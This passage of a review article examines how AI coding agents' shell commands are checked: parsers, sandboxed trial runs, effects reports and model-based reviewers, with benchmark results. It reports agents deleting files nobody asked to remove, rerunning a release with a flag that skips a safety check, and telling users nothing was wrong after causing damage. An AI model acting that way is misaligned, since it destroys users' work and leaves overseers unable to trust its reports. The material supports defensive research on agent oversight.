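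A checker can also answer "unknown". Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, built one that does this for pipelines and other constructs whose targets it can't list in advance. Jing's checker also can't carry information from one statement to the next or detect effects outside the file system. When static analysis can't settle the question, Lazarek and colleagues suggest monitoring the script while it runs and stopping it just before a dangerous step.

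Undecidability limits checkers that must handle every possible program, but many of the commands agents run are a single line with no loops. A checker can analyse these exactly if it knows what each program they call does and what is on the disk. In practice, missing information about the programs or the disk is likely to cause more trouble than undecidability.

### Two readings of the same text

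A checker's verdict on a command always depends on the unstated assumption that the shell will divide the text into the same programs and arguments as the checker did. If the shell divides it differently, even a correct proof about the command is useless.

Static analysis of shell commands is hard because the shell changes a command before running it. Greenberg and Blatt's *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes four stages of expansion. The shell first fills in home directories, variables, arithmetic and the output of nested commands. It then splits some of the results at spaces, replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with matching file names, and removes quotation marks. If `x` contains `a b`, then `ls $x` looks for two files called `a` and `b`, while `ls "$x"` looks for one file called `a b`.

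A checker has to reproduce all of this, and there is no single correct behaviour to copy. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 uses of the word "unspecified" in the parts of the POSIX standard that concern the shell. They compared seven shells with a mathematical model they had built and found bugs in several of the shells, in the standard itself, and in its official tests. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight production coding agents and found that the command a checker approves sometimes differs from the one the shell runs.

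Improving the checker's parser would make disagreements rarer, but the harness would still read the text twice, once to check it and once to run it. Li proposes fixing this by having the harness read the text only once.

### Running exactly what was checked

Li's system, ShellPlan, translates a command into a plan, checks the plan, and carries it out without passing the text to a shell. Take this harmless command:

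`git status && ls src`

The plan has two steps. The first starts `git` with the argument `status`, and the second starts `ls` with the argument `src` if the first succeeds. ShellPlan checks each step against a specification of the options and arguments its program may receive. If both steps pass, ShellPlan starts `git` directly through the operating system, waits for the result, and then starts `ls`.

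Some arguments depend on variables or on the files present, so ShellPlan can't determine them in advance. It fills them in when it reaches the step that uses them and checks the completed arguments again before starting the program. It supports only part of the Bash language and refers everything else to the user, so it doesn't rely on guesses about what unusual constructs mean.

Li proves that, apart from a few fixed read-only checks, ShellPlan directly starts only programs in the approved plan. A translation mistake can still matter, but it affects the check and the execution in the same way. In a test of 1,523 Bash commands, ShellPlan accepted 434, and 407 of those produced exactly the same results as Bash. Most of the rest differed for reasons such as output limits or changing system information. In one case ShellPlan printed the wrong text, but it ran nothing it had not checked.

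Li also gave ten models a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks, with no person available to approve anything that a checker referred to the user:

| Check before each command | Harmful runs that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless runs completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| A remote language model | 6 | 87 | 6.1 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 milliseconds |

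ShellPlan stopped every attack but also stopped more useful work. This is partly because four of the ten harmless tasks deliberately included requests for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. The six most capable models usually found another way to do the job and completed 56 of their 60 harmless runs, while the four smaller models completed 18 of 40. In a real product, a user could approve many of the refused commands but would have to answer more prompts.

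The number of prompts would depend heavily on how an agent tends to write its commands. In recordings of real agents, ShellPlan accepted 75% of the read-only commands in one collection and none in another. Every command in the second collection began with `cd`, which changes the current folder and which ShellPlan doesn't yet support. Adding support for `cd` and one other command would remove about 90% of the reasons for refusal across both collections.

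The security results also need some caution, because Li designed both ShellPlan and the tests, and two rounds of close inspection found 14 security flaws in earlier versions. The proof covers the design, but programmers can still make mistakes implementing it. A second proof establishes limits on which files a plan can change, but it assumes that each program follows its specification and that the software outside the project is trustworthy.

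That second proof doesn't cover programs that run a project's own code. In one test, Li allowed `pytest`, which runs a project's Python tests, under a policy that otherwise permitted only reading. Of the 398 commands that ShellPlan accepted, 44 had effects that the policy prohibited, all of them `pytest` runs. ShellPlan had started the right program with the right arguments, but the prohibited effects came from test code that was not in the plan.

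## Harm that does not appear in the command's text

Many everyday commands, like `pytest`, name a job whose instructions are in another file. When an agent runs `make clean`, `make` runs the shell commands listed under `clean` in the project's Makefile. By convention those commands delete build output, but nothing enforces this. `npm test` likewise runs commands defined in the project's files, and installing a package can run scripts that came with it. Each of these commands can do anything the files specify, within the permissions of the user's account.

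Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example with two projects. In both, a user asks the agent to remove the build output and recompile, and the agent proposes this command:

`make clean && make`

In one project, the `clean` target deletes only `build/`. In the other, it deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the project's history. The request and the command are identical in both projects, so a reviewer who sees only those can approve the harmless run and block the harmful one only by luck. Parsing the command doesn't help, because the parse tree is also the same.

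Reading the Makefile would be enough in this example, but people don't always read what is in front of them. Players of scalex.dev's game usually approved `npm run analyze` even with its script on the screen. The files also don't always show whether a command is harmful. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production.

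### The 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, which give some idea of how such damage happens in practice. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any resulting harm.

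To classify the reports, the researchers labelled 100 by hand and then had an agent label all 290. They compared the agent's labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the others by hand, and refined the definitions as they went. One report can have several causes, including these:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The agent pursued a different goal from the user's | 76 |
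| A filter judged the command's text without regard to its effects | 52 |
| The agent understood the task but went beyond its scope | 50 |
| The prompt told the user too little about the effects | 31 |

In one wrong-goal case, an agent deleted files it was supposed to archive. In a wrong-scope case, the user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code. A list of deleted files would have exposed both mistakes, but only to a reviewer who knew what the user had asked for.

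The agents were unreliable at reporting harm. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction to harm or a demonstrated attack, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent erased a file and immediately afterward reported no problems. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss.

These are counts of published complaints, so they don't measure how often agents damage files. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a missing notes file, and they can't post about damage they never notice, so the counts probably underrepresent the less noticeable side effects of routine builds.

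### Tools that preview a command

Some programs have a dry-run option for previewing what a command would do. For example, `make -n clean` normally prints the commands under the `clean` target without running them, which would expose the deletion of `src/` in Wu and colleagues' example. But if the target called a script, the dry run would print only the script's name. Three of the seven participants in Horowitz and Heer's user study said they put `echo` in front of risky commands so that the shell prints them instead of running them. This shows which file names the shell has filled in, but not what the program would do with them.

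A more general method is to run the command and intercept its changes. The tool `maybe`, by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, blocks a program's changes to files but returns results to the program as if they had succeeded. It then lists the attempted changes, and the user can choose to run the command again for real. A program that behaves differently the second time could do something that wasn't on the list. In the tool's manual page, *maybe(1)*, Kitt (2016) warns against using `maybe` on untrusted code because it blocks only a few system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system.

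`try`, which Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe, needs only one run. It places an overlay on top of the computer's files. The command can read the real files through the overlay, but anything it writes or deletes changes only the overlay. Consider this command, which deletes everything in the current folder with "tmp" in its name:

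`find . -name '*tmp*' -delete`

`find` has no dry-run option, but with `try`, the user sees that the command would delete the folder `tmp_build/` and the file `tmp.log`, and can apply all, some or none of the changes. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to catch accidents, and they exclude programs written to get around it.

Applying only some of a command's changes can break a project, for example when a command renames a file and updates its path in a settings file, but the user accepts only the renaming. *Flowsh* (2026), a design for an agent's shell, therefore has the user accept or reject all of a command's changes together. The shell prompts the user only when a policy blocks one of the changes, and the prompt lists the blocked files.

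An overlay also hides the new files from the user's other programs until the user accepts them. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes changing the real files immediately and saving the old versions. The user can work with the results for days and still undo a command after discovering a problem. However, undoing an early command can conflict with later ones that relied on its changes.

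### Letting the agent undo its own commands

YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes in a staging area. The agent sees the changes as if they were real, but only the user can commit them. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so if the list of changed files looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so when a program tries to open a file the user hasn't yet allowed or denied access to, YoloFS stops the program and asks the user. In the tampered-build example, the user would see a request to read their SSH key, which is much easier to judge than a build command. The user can also turn the answer into a rule that applies to that file whichever program tries to open it.

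The researchers tested YoloFS on their 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a packaging command deleted the source folder, the readme and the licence. Claude Code returned to an earlier snapshot and traced the deletions through the Makefile and the scripts it called.

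In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source folder to its destination, then deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of deployment. An installer overwrote two settings files, and the agent judged the new contents safe. A settings checker changed two files, and the agent took the changes for expected fixes. The user could still have rejected these changes before committing them, but no users took part in the experiment. Someone reviewing a whole session might well make the same mistake, since each change has an innocent explanation that fits the task. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so their lists of changes were much shorter than a real project's would be.

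On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times without it. YoloFS read and wrote files about as fast as an ordinary Linux filesystem.

### Running the command before deciding

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, gives the list of effects to a separate reviewer before the agent sees any result. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. For each command it proposes, Caper does the following:

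1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there, with the network switched off and a time limit. A tracing program records the command's system calls, and Caper holds back the output.
3. It condenses the trace into an effects report. This lists lasting changes to files, attempted network connections, output, and any reads of credentials or other protected files. For small text files it includes the changed lines.
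4. A language model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the effects report, and decides whether the effects fit the task.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The third step is necessary because even a simple command produces a long trace, mostly of programs loading their own parts. In one test, the median trace was 62.5 kilobytes and the median effects report was 0.9 kilobytes. The report also lists the files a program had read before it sent or printed anything, because what it sent or printed may contain data from those files. If Caper finds a password or key in the output, it records only the kind of secret. If Caper has to leave events out, it records how many.

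In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like a check of the project's dependencies. According to the effects report, the script read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys, and tried to contact three outside addresses. The connections failed because the container had no network. The reviewer blocked the command because neither action belongs in a dependency check.

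Telling the agent why a command was blocked can help it finish the job safely. In another case, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command for losing data without a backup. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only the migration.

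### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

To test whether reviewers could recognise hidden harm, Wu and colleagues extended Zhong and colleagues' tasks. They took 13 small projects, each with an ordinary request such as formatting the code, and wrote tools that carried out the request but also deleted or overwrote a file the request didn't mention. They packaged each tool in up to four forms: a readable script, a Makefile that called a script, a longer chain of scripts, or a compiled program without its source code. This produced 102 dangerous tasks.

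Each dangerous task has a safe version that differs only in the tool's code. The safe tool does the same job without the damage, so blocking it is always a mistake. The researchers ran every tool to confirm that the dangerous ones caused damage and the safe ones didn't.

They compared Caper with six existing systems. CARE, the static checker described earlier, judges the command's text. TS-Guard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are language models trained to detect unsafe actions or text. The other two are Claude Code's auto mode and YoloFS.

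| System | Dangerous tasks with the harmful command blocked | Safe twins blocked | Dangerous tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | – | – | 71.6% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 67.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| YoloFS | – | – | 35.3% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

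For the five systems without observed effects, the first two columns are almost identical. None of them could distinguish a dangerous task from its twin, and a stricter threshold would have blocked more of both. Caper blocked one of 102 twins, and its two columns differ by about 83 points. It probably caught somewhat more than 84.3% of harmful commands, because in some tasks the agent may never have run the harmful tool. That would also explain why nearly three in ten tasks ended without harm with no review.

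Tasks in which TS-Guard reviewed the agent's commands ended in harm more often than tasks in which commands ran without approval. TS-Guard blocked 39% of the commands, but rarely the harmful ones. Some of the blocked commands may have been the agent's attempts to inspect the tool, which would have revealed the danger.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer and a small Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. In that setup, 62.7% of dangerous tasks ended in harm. Because of the models used, this figure does not measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. In the cleanest comparison, the researchers replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper and kept both models the same, and the share fell to 6.9%.

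The YoloFS figure counts damage still in the staging area, before the user has had a chance to reject it. The agent undid at least one command in 66 of the 102 tasks, and only three of those tasks ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of them ended in harm. So the agent could usually repair damage once it recognised it.

The test also suits Caper. Caper's designers built the test, and the harm in every task is a missing or altered file, which an effects report shows directly.

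### Text, predicted effects and observed effects

A harness could have a model read the files and predict an untrusted command's effects instead of running the command. Wu and colleagues tried this on the same tasks. The model followed references between files, up to three levels deep, and gave the reviewer its prediction in place of the effects report.

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
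|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented about as much harm as observations, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks and could be chance. But they didn't reduce how often the reviewer blocked safe twins, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the reviewer remaining uncertain. The reviewer blocked every twin that was a compiled program, which is understandable because the model couldn't read them. More surprisingly, it also blocked 46% of the twins that were readable scripts. A prediction that a script seemed harmless was apparently much less convincing than a record showing that it had changed only the right files.

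When the reviewer saw only the command, it blocked every twin that ran a bare script or compiled program, such as `./run.sh`, but hardly any that ran `make go`, although the tools did the same work.

The reviewer did best with just the command and the effects report: 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked no twins. This is possibly because the conversation gives a reviewer more reasons to excuse damage. The result probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary work, where the user may have asked for the same deletion. In these tasks the user never wanted the damaged file changed, so the reviewer didn't need to see the request.

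The report's level of detail also matters. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines and left only file names and sizes, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. All of the increase came from overwritten files, because a reviewer can recognize a deletion without seeing the file's contents. The reviewer also has to be able to use the evidence. With a weaker model, the effects report cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model had been preventing harm largely by blocking commands at random, and the report led it to approve more of them.

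### Results on SABER

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, SABER, covers a wider range of dangers. In some tasks, a project file contains malicious instructions. In others, the agent can choose between a safe and a risky way to do the job. In still others, a request sounds reasonable, but evidence in the project shows that it would be dangerous there. Hu and colleagues judge each run by the commands the agent used and the resulting state of the project, so a refusal in the conversation doesn't count if the agent has already done the damage.

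On the 682 tasks that use only the shell, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 19.7% of runs with no approval. The existing systems ranged from 14.8% for auto mode to 21.2% for YoloFS. Wu and colleagues calculated these rates after correcting SABER's scoring, which sometimes counted harmless actions, such as searching for a command's name, as harm. Under the original scoring, Caper's rate was still lower than auto mode's, at 9.0% compared with 16.0%.

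SABER has no safe twins, so it is hard to judge how much this protection interfered with safe work. Caper blocked 24% of all commands and at least one command in 79% of tasks. Many of those blocks were presumably right, since every task contains a danger. But with Caper, agents safely completed 48.6% of the tasks, compared with 57.4% with no approval, and they declined or paused to ask the user about twice as often. The 1.0% false-block rate from the twins may therefore be too low an estimate for more varied work.

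Caper did worst on data destruction, where 14.3% of tasks still ended in harm, slightly more than with auto mode. An effects report clearly shows a deletion, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the user wanted it.

### What a trial run can miss

Restoring a snapshot can't take back a message that has left the computer. Caper therefore switches the network off, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a real product could send traffic to a recording proxy that answers with placeholders. The proxy can detect a leak, but a command that needs a real answer will fail or take an unusual path. Horowitz and Heer likewise note that script previews can't simulate an arbitrary server's reply. Wu and colleagues also propose allowing approved addresses, such as package registries, because a rollback removes whatever the command downloads, but the rollback doesn't undo what the request did on the remote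 server.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a proxy to hold each outgoing request. The proxy records the request's destination and contents, checks the request and everything the command has done so far against a policy, and then forwards or drops the request. The command can receive a real answer this way, but the proxy cannot recall a request after forwarding it, whatever the command does later.

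Delayed behaviour is harder to handle. A command might install a hook, a script that Git runs at the next commit. The effects report would show a new file but not what the file will do. Wu and colleagues instruct the reviewer to look for anything that a command sets up to run later, and not to treat a trial run that shows no harm as proof of safety. Caper doesn't review file edits. Wu and colleagues reason that if an edit plants harmful code, Caper will observe the harm when a later command runs that code. This holds only for commands that go through Caper. If the user makes the next commit by hand, outside the container, Caper won't trace the hook.

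Programs that keep running in the background raise a similar problem, since they can act after the reviewer has decided. Sistla and colleagues pause such programs until the decision and then resume or stop them. Their tracing stops when the main command ends, so a cautious policy would refuse background programs.

A program's behaviour can also depend on the time, chance or the computer it runs on. Caper partly avoids this because it keeps the results of the run it observed and doesn't repeat the command after approval. But the same tool may behave differently the next time the agent uses it. Wu and colleagues didn't include an attacker who adapts to Caper in either of their benchmarks, and they leave that to future work.

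In their tests, Caper's sandbox added only about half a second to an allowed command and one and a half seconds to a blocked one. The reviewing model took about three seconds with or without an effects report, and the total cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 US cents. But the median command ran for less than a tenth of a second. A build that takes 20 minutes would have to finish, or reach the time limit, before the review could begin. If the reviewer approved it, Caper would keep the result and little time would be lost, but a block would waste the 20 minutes.

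## Ordinary commands that exceed what the user asked for

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up their old branches and the agent also deletes a colleague's. An effects report would list the deletions, but a reviewer can't recognise the mistake without knowing what the developer meant.

Overreach is an action beyond what the user asked for, whether or not anyone intended harm. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally define it as an action that the request authorises neither explicitly nor implicitly, and that either changes something or reads something sensitive. The hard part is deciding what a request authorises implicitly. In one of their tests, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obvious rubbish. A third, `.env.old`, looks like rubbish but is the only copy of the credentials for a live service. Three of the four agents deleted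 it.

In that test, the agent lacked a fact about the file. An agent can also choose the wrong target. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Or an agent can put finishing the task ahead of limits the user would want kept. When a release command failed a safety check, another agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. Wrong goals and exceeded scopes were also among the most common causes in Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports.

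### The argument from intent

There is a simple argument for leaving these cases to people:

1. A rule can test only the form of a command.
2. Whether a command is authorised depends on what the user intended.
3. The user knows what they intended.
4. Therefore, the user should judge the command.

Static analysis can't judge intent. Jing writes that a gate in front of a command "decides nothing about the *intent*", only about the action. But a model-based reviewer can read the user's messages, which are evidence of intent. When Anthropic tried a reviewer that saw only the agent's tool calls, it missed less overreach than the other versions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Including the user's messages let the reviewer approve more of the requested work, but also gave it more chances to infer permission that the user hadn't given.

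### Overreach that model-based reviewers approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions from employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic chose actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

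In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand.

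A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much harder test called AmPermBench. It has 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many are deliberately vague, and the targets the user may change are alongside similar ones the user may not change. For example, one request is to clean up stale jobs for a range of tickets, but some of the matching jobs belong to other people.

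Claude Code's agent attempted 253 changes in these tasks, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that affected an unauthorised target. This was partly because 93 of the changes were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it often edited the project's list of files instead.

Even among the 160 changes that reached the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that it judged how broad a command was instead of checking whether the user had authorised its target. Auto mode missed more overreach when requests named a single target than when they covered a wide range. This pattern was weaker within individual tasks, so the mix of tasks accounts for part of the difference.

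Claude Code has changed since then. In March the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. Anthropic has also given the reviewer more information about the project. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the AmPermBench tasks on recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. In the table, *C* is again the catch rate and *F* the false-block rate:

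| Test | *C* | *F* | *C* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's own test, March | 83% | 0.4% | 83 points |
| Claude Code, AmPermBench, April (reviewed changes only) | 30% | 32% | −2 points |
| Claude Code, AmPermBench tasks, November | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| Codex, AmPermBench tasks, November | 7% | 10% | −3 points |
| Qwen Code, AmPermBench tasks, November | 20% | 31% | −11 points |

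Chance alone could explain each of the three gaps in November. The Claude Code result is based on only 24 cases of overreach, too few to show whether the product improved after April.

The March result looks much better mainly because the tests differ. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and most ordinary tool calls look nothing like the 52 dangerous ones. In AmPermBench, an authorised action and an unauthorised one may differ only in the name of a job. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate with the 17%, since few real requests are as ambiguous as the ones in their test. Still, the argument from intent is about commands that look the same whether or not the user wanted them, and AmPermBench is closer to testing those.

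### Limits that nobody stated

The reviewers' poor results give the second premise less support than they seem to. The reviewers had to infer what the user intended and usually got it wrong, but a stranger reading the same requests would usually have had to guess too. Yang and colleagues found that in 132 of the 143 cases of overreach, the action broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of earlier commands. For example, a request might mention "the stale jobs" while the answer key allowed the agent to cancel only the user's own.

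*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 69 kinds of operations task, each worded in 32 ways, with permission prompts turned off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. Vague descriptions of the target caused most of the wrong-object errors. The agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that the action would affect a shared or live system.

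Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests. For a clean-up of stored files, the added sentence might specify that the agent could delete only development files that belonged to the user and to one component. They resubmitted the recorded actions to each product's reviewer, once with the original request and once with the limits stated:

| Product | Overreach approved, original request | Overreach approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
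|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter threshold could not have done. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company didn't help. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to complete any of the detailed reviews and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

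Some errors remained even when the limits were stated. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 unauthorised actions as medium-risk and poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged the damage to be small or reversible.

The agents also behaved better when the requests stated the limits. In 384 fresh runs, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action. Qu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed a paragraph about permitted actions from their requests, and Claude Code's rate of overreach rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. (This rate counts actions by the agent, so its closeness to the reviewer's 17% miss rate is a coincidence.) Qu and colleagues consider requests with stated limits a poor test because an agent can simply compare each action with the text, but that is also a good reason to state limits when the aim is to get work done safely.

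These results are a best case because Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. Real users would have to think of them in advance, and nobody tested what happens when a user leaves one out. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents ask for clarification when the scope is unclear, but auto mode currently encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask.

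### What users know at the prompt

Users generally know their own goals, as the third premise assumes, but they may not know enough about a command's target to tell whether the command serves those goals. For example, a user who wants to cancel only their own jobs may see a permission prompt for a command that cancels `job-4812-s` and not know whose job it is. A user who asked for a tidy folder may have forgotten that `.env.old` holds the only copy of some credentials. They would recognise the mistake if someone told them, but the command shows only the file's name.

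Nor do people judge permission requests by intent alone. In Salerno and colleagues' October 2026 study, 107 practitioners answered questions about what made them more or less willing to grant a request:

| What the request involved | Effect on willingness to grant it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | More willing | 98.1% |
| A controlled or isolated environment | More willing | 82.2% |
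| Clearly limited access | More willing | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less willing | 69.2% |
| An action that did not fit the task | Less willing | 67.3% |

A checker can establish most of these facts, often more reliably than a person at a prompt. It can look up whether the agent is running in a sandbox, and a parser can identify many deletions. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups and Git for this. A checker could test whether a backup exists. Only the last row depends directly on what the user wanted, and a checker may be able to infer that from the user's messages.

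Two interviewees described agents that did more than they were asked to do. A prompt couldn't have stopped this because the interviewees had already granted permission. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. The other found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the readme. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

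Even a refusal can leave the user's intention unclear. After a third interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Someone who rejects a command that reads a password file might object only to that command, or to any approach that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify which they mean.

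### Plans, commands and flagged sessions

The argument also assumes that users will apply what they know when a prompt appears. Yan's participants, whose only job was to review an assistant's actions, blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Anthropic reports that in everyday use, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests.

A plan describes the intended work before the agent starts editing, in terms closer to the user's request. The user might notice that the plan covers the shared server when they meant only their own machine. Later, the same mistake may appear only as one word in a long deletion command. Reading one plan also takes less time than reading 50 commands.

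However, we can't conclude from the two rejection rates that people catch more overreach in plans. Anthropic's plan prompt offers "No, keep planning", which lets the user request changes, so many rejections may be requests for ordinary revisions. Users may also reject a plan because it is slow or badly designed, whereas most individual commands are probably fine. A fair comparison would require planting the same overreach in plans and in commands and counting how often users noticed it in each.

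An agent's commands can also exceed what the user asked for after the user has approved a plan. A plan to "remove stale branches" is as vague as the request it came from, and the agent may not have chosen the branches yet. Users can add the missing limits by editing the plan before they approve it.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is a more direct measure of overreach because it counted serious unrequested harm, which occurred in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

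But both figures are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, and flagging may work differently in the two modes. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The published difference would appear even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for instance, the safety systems also flagged sessions because of dangerous commands that auto mode had blocked.

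The bias could also run the other way and make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many sessions each mode had and how many of them Anthropic flagged. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis.

The grading is also uncertain, because a model graded how explicitly the user had requested each harmful action. Auto mode's reviewer gets this same judgement wrong in most of the misses Anthropic examined. If the grader also interpreted vague requests too broadly, it would have classed some overreach as requested. Those errors could favour auto mode, since the overreach its reviewer misses often looks authorised.

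The comparison therefore can't show that auto mode prevents more overreach than manual approval. But it is evidence against the argument from intent, because serious unrequested harm occurred even when users who knew what they wanted were approving actions themselves.

### Giving a reviewer more context

Some facts that once only the user knew are easy to pass to a checker, such as whether a `git push` would send code to a public repository. Anthropic's auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs, so it can catch a leak that a user would catch only by remembering the repository's settings.

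According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the reviewer treats a repository as private unless the server and repository name suggest otherwise or it has read evidence that the repository is public. When Claude Code itself sends the review request, the reviewer can't read the output of earlier commands, so if the agent looks up the repository and finds that it is public, the reviewer may not have this information unless the user mentions it.

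Another example is `git reset --hard`, which returns a project's files to a saved version and discards uncommitted changes. The command is harmless if there are none, but it could otherwise destroy a day's work. Auto mode's reviewer now receives the repository's status before such a command, so it can tell whether there are uncommitted changes. The status doesn't show whether the user still wants them. They may be a failed experiment that the user has just asked the agent to abandon, or work the user did by hand that morning.

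Anthropic added the repository information and rules for handling data after the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of the changes, and the test used deliberate attacks, which are different from an agent misreading a vague request.

Giving a reviewer more context can help or hurt. In March, Anthropic found that showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the output of earlier commands made it worse at catching overreach. Yang and colleagues tested earlier output separately, using ten model configurations. With the original requests, the overall miss rate was about the same with earlier output (62%) as without it (58%). When the requests stated the limits, adding earlier output cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%.

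Job cancellations show why reviewers need both the limits and the output of earlier commands. The cancellation command may contain only the job's identifier, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. When the reviewers saw the limits but not the output, they missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations because they knew the rule but not whose job it was. They missed 4% when they saw both. A permission prompt that displayed the owner's name would help a person in the same way.

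Anthropic withholds command output from the reviewer partly because it may contain hostile instructions. The harness could instead look up a few specific facts, such as a job's owner, and pass only those to the reviewer. It already does something similar with the repository's status.

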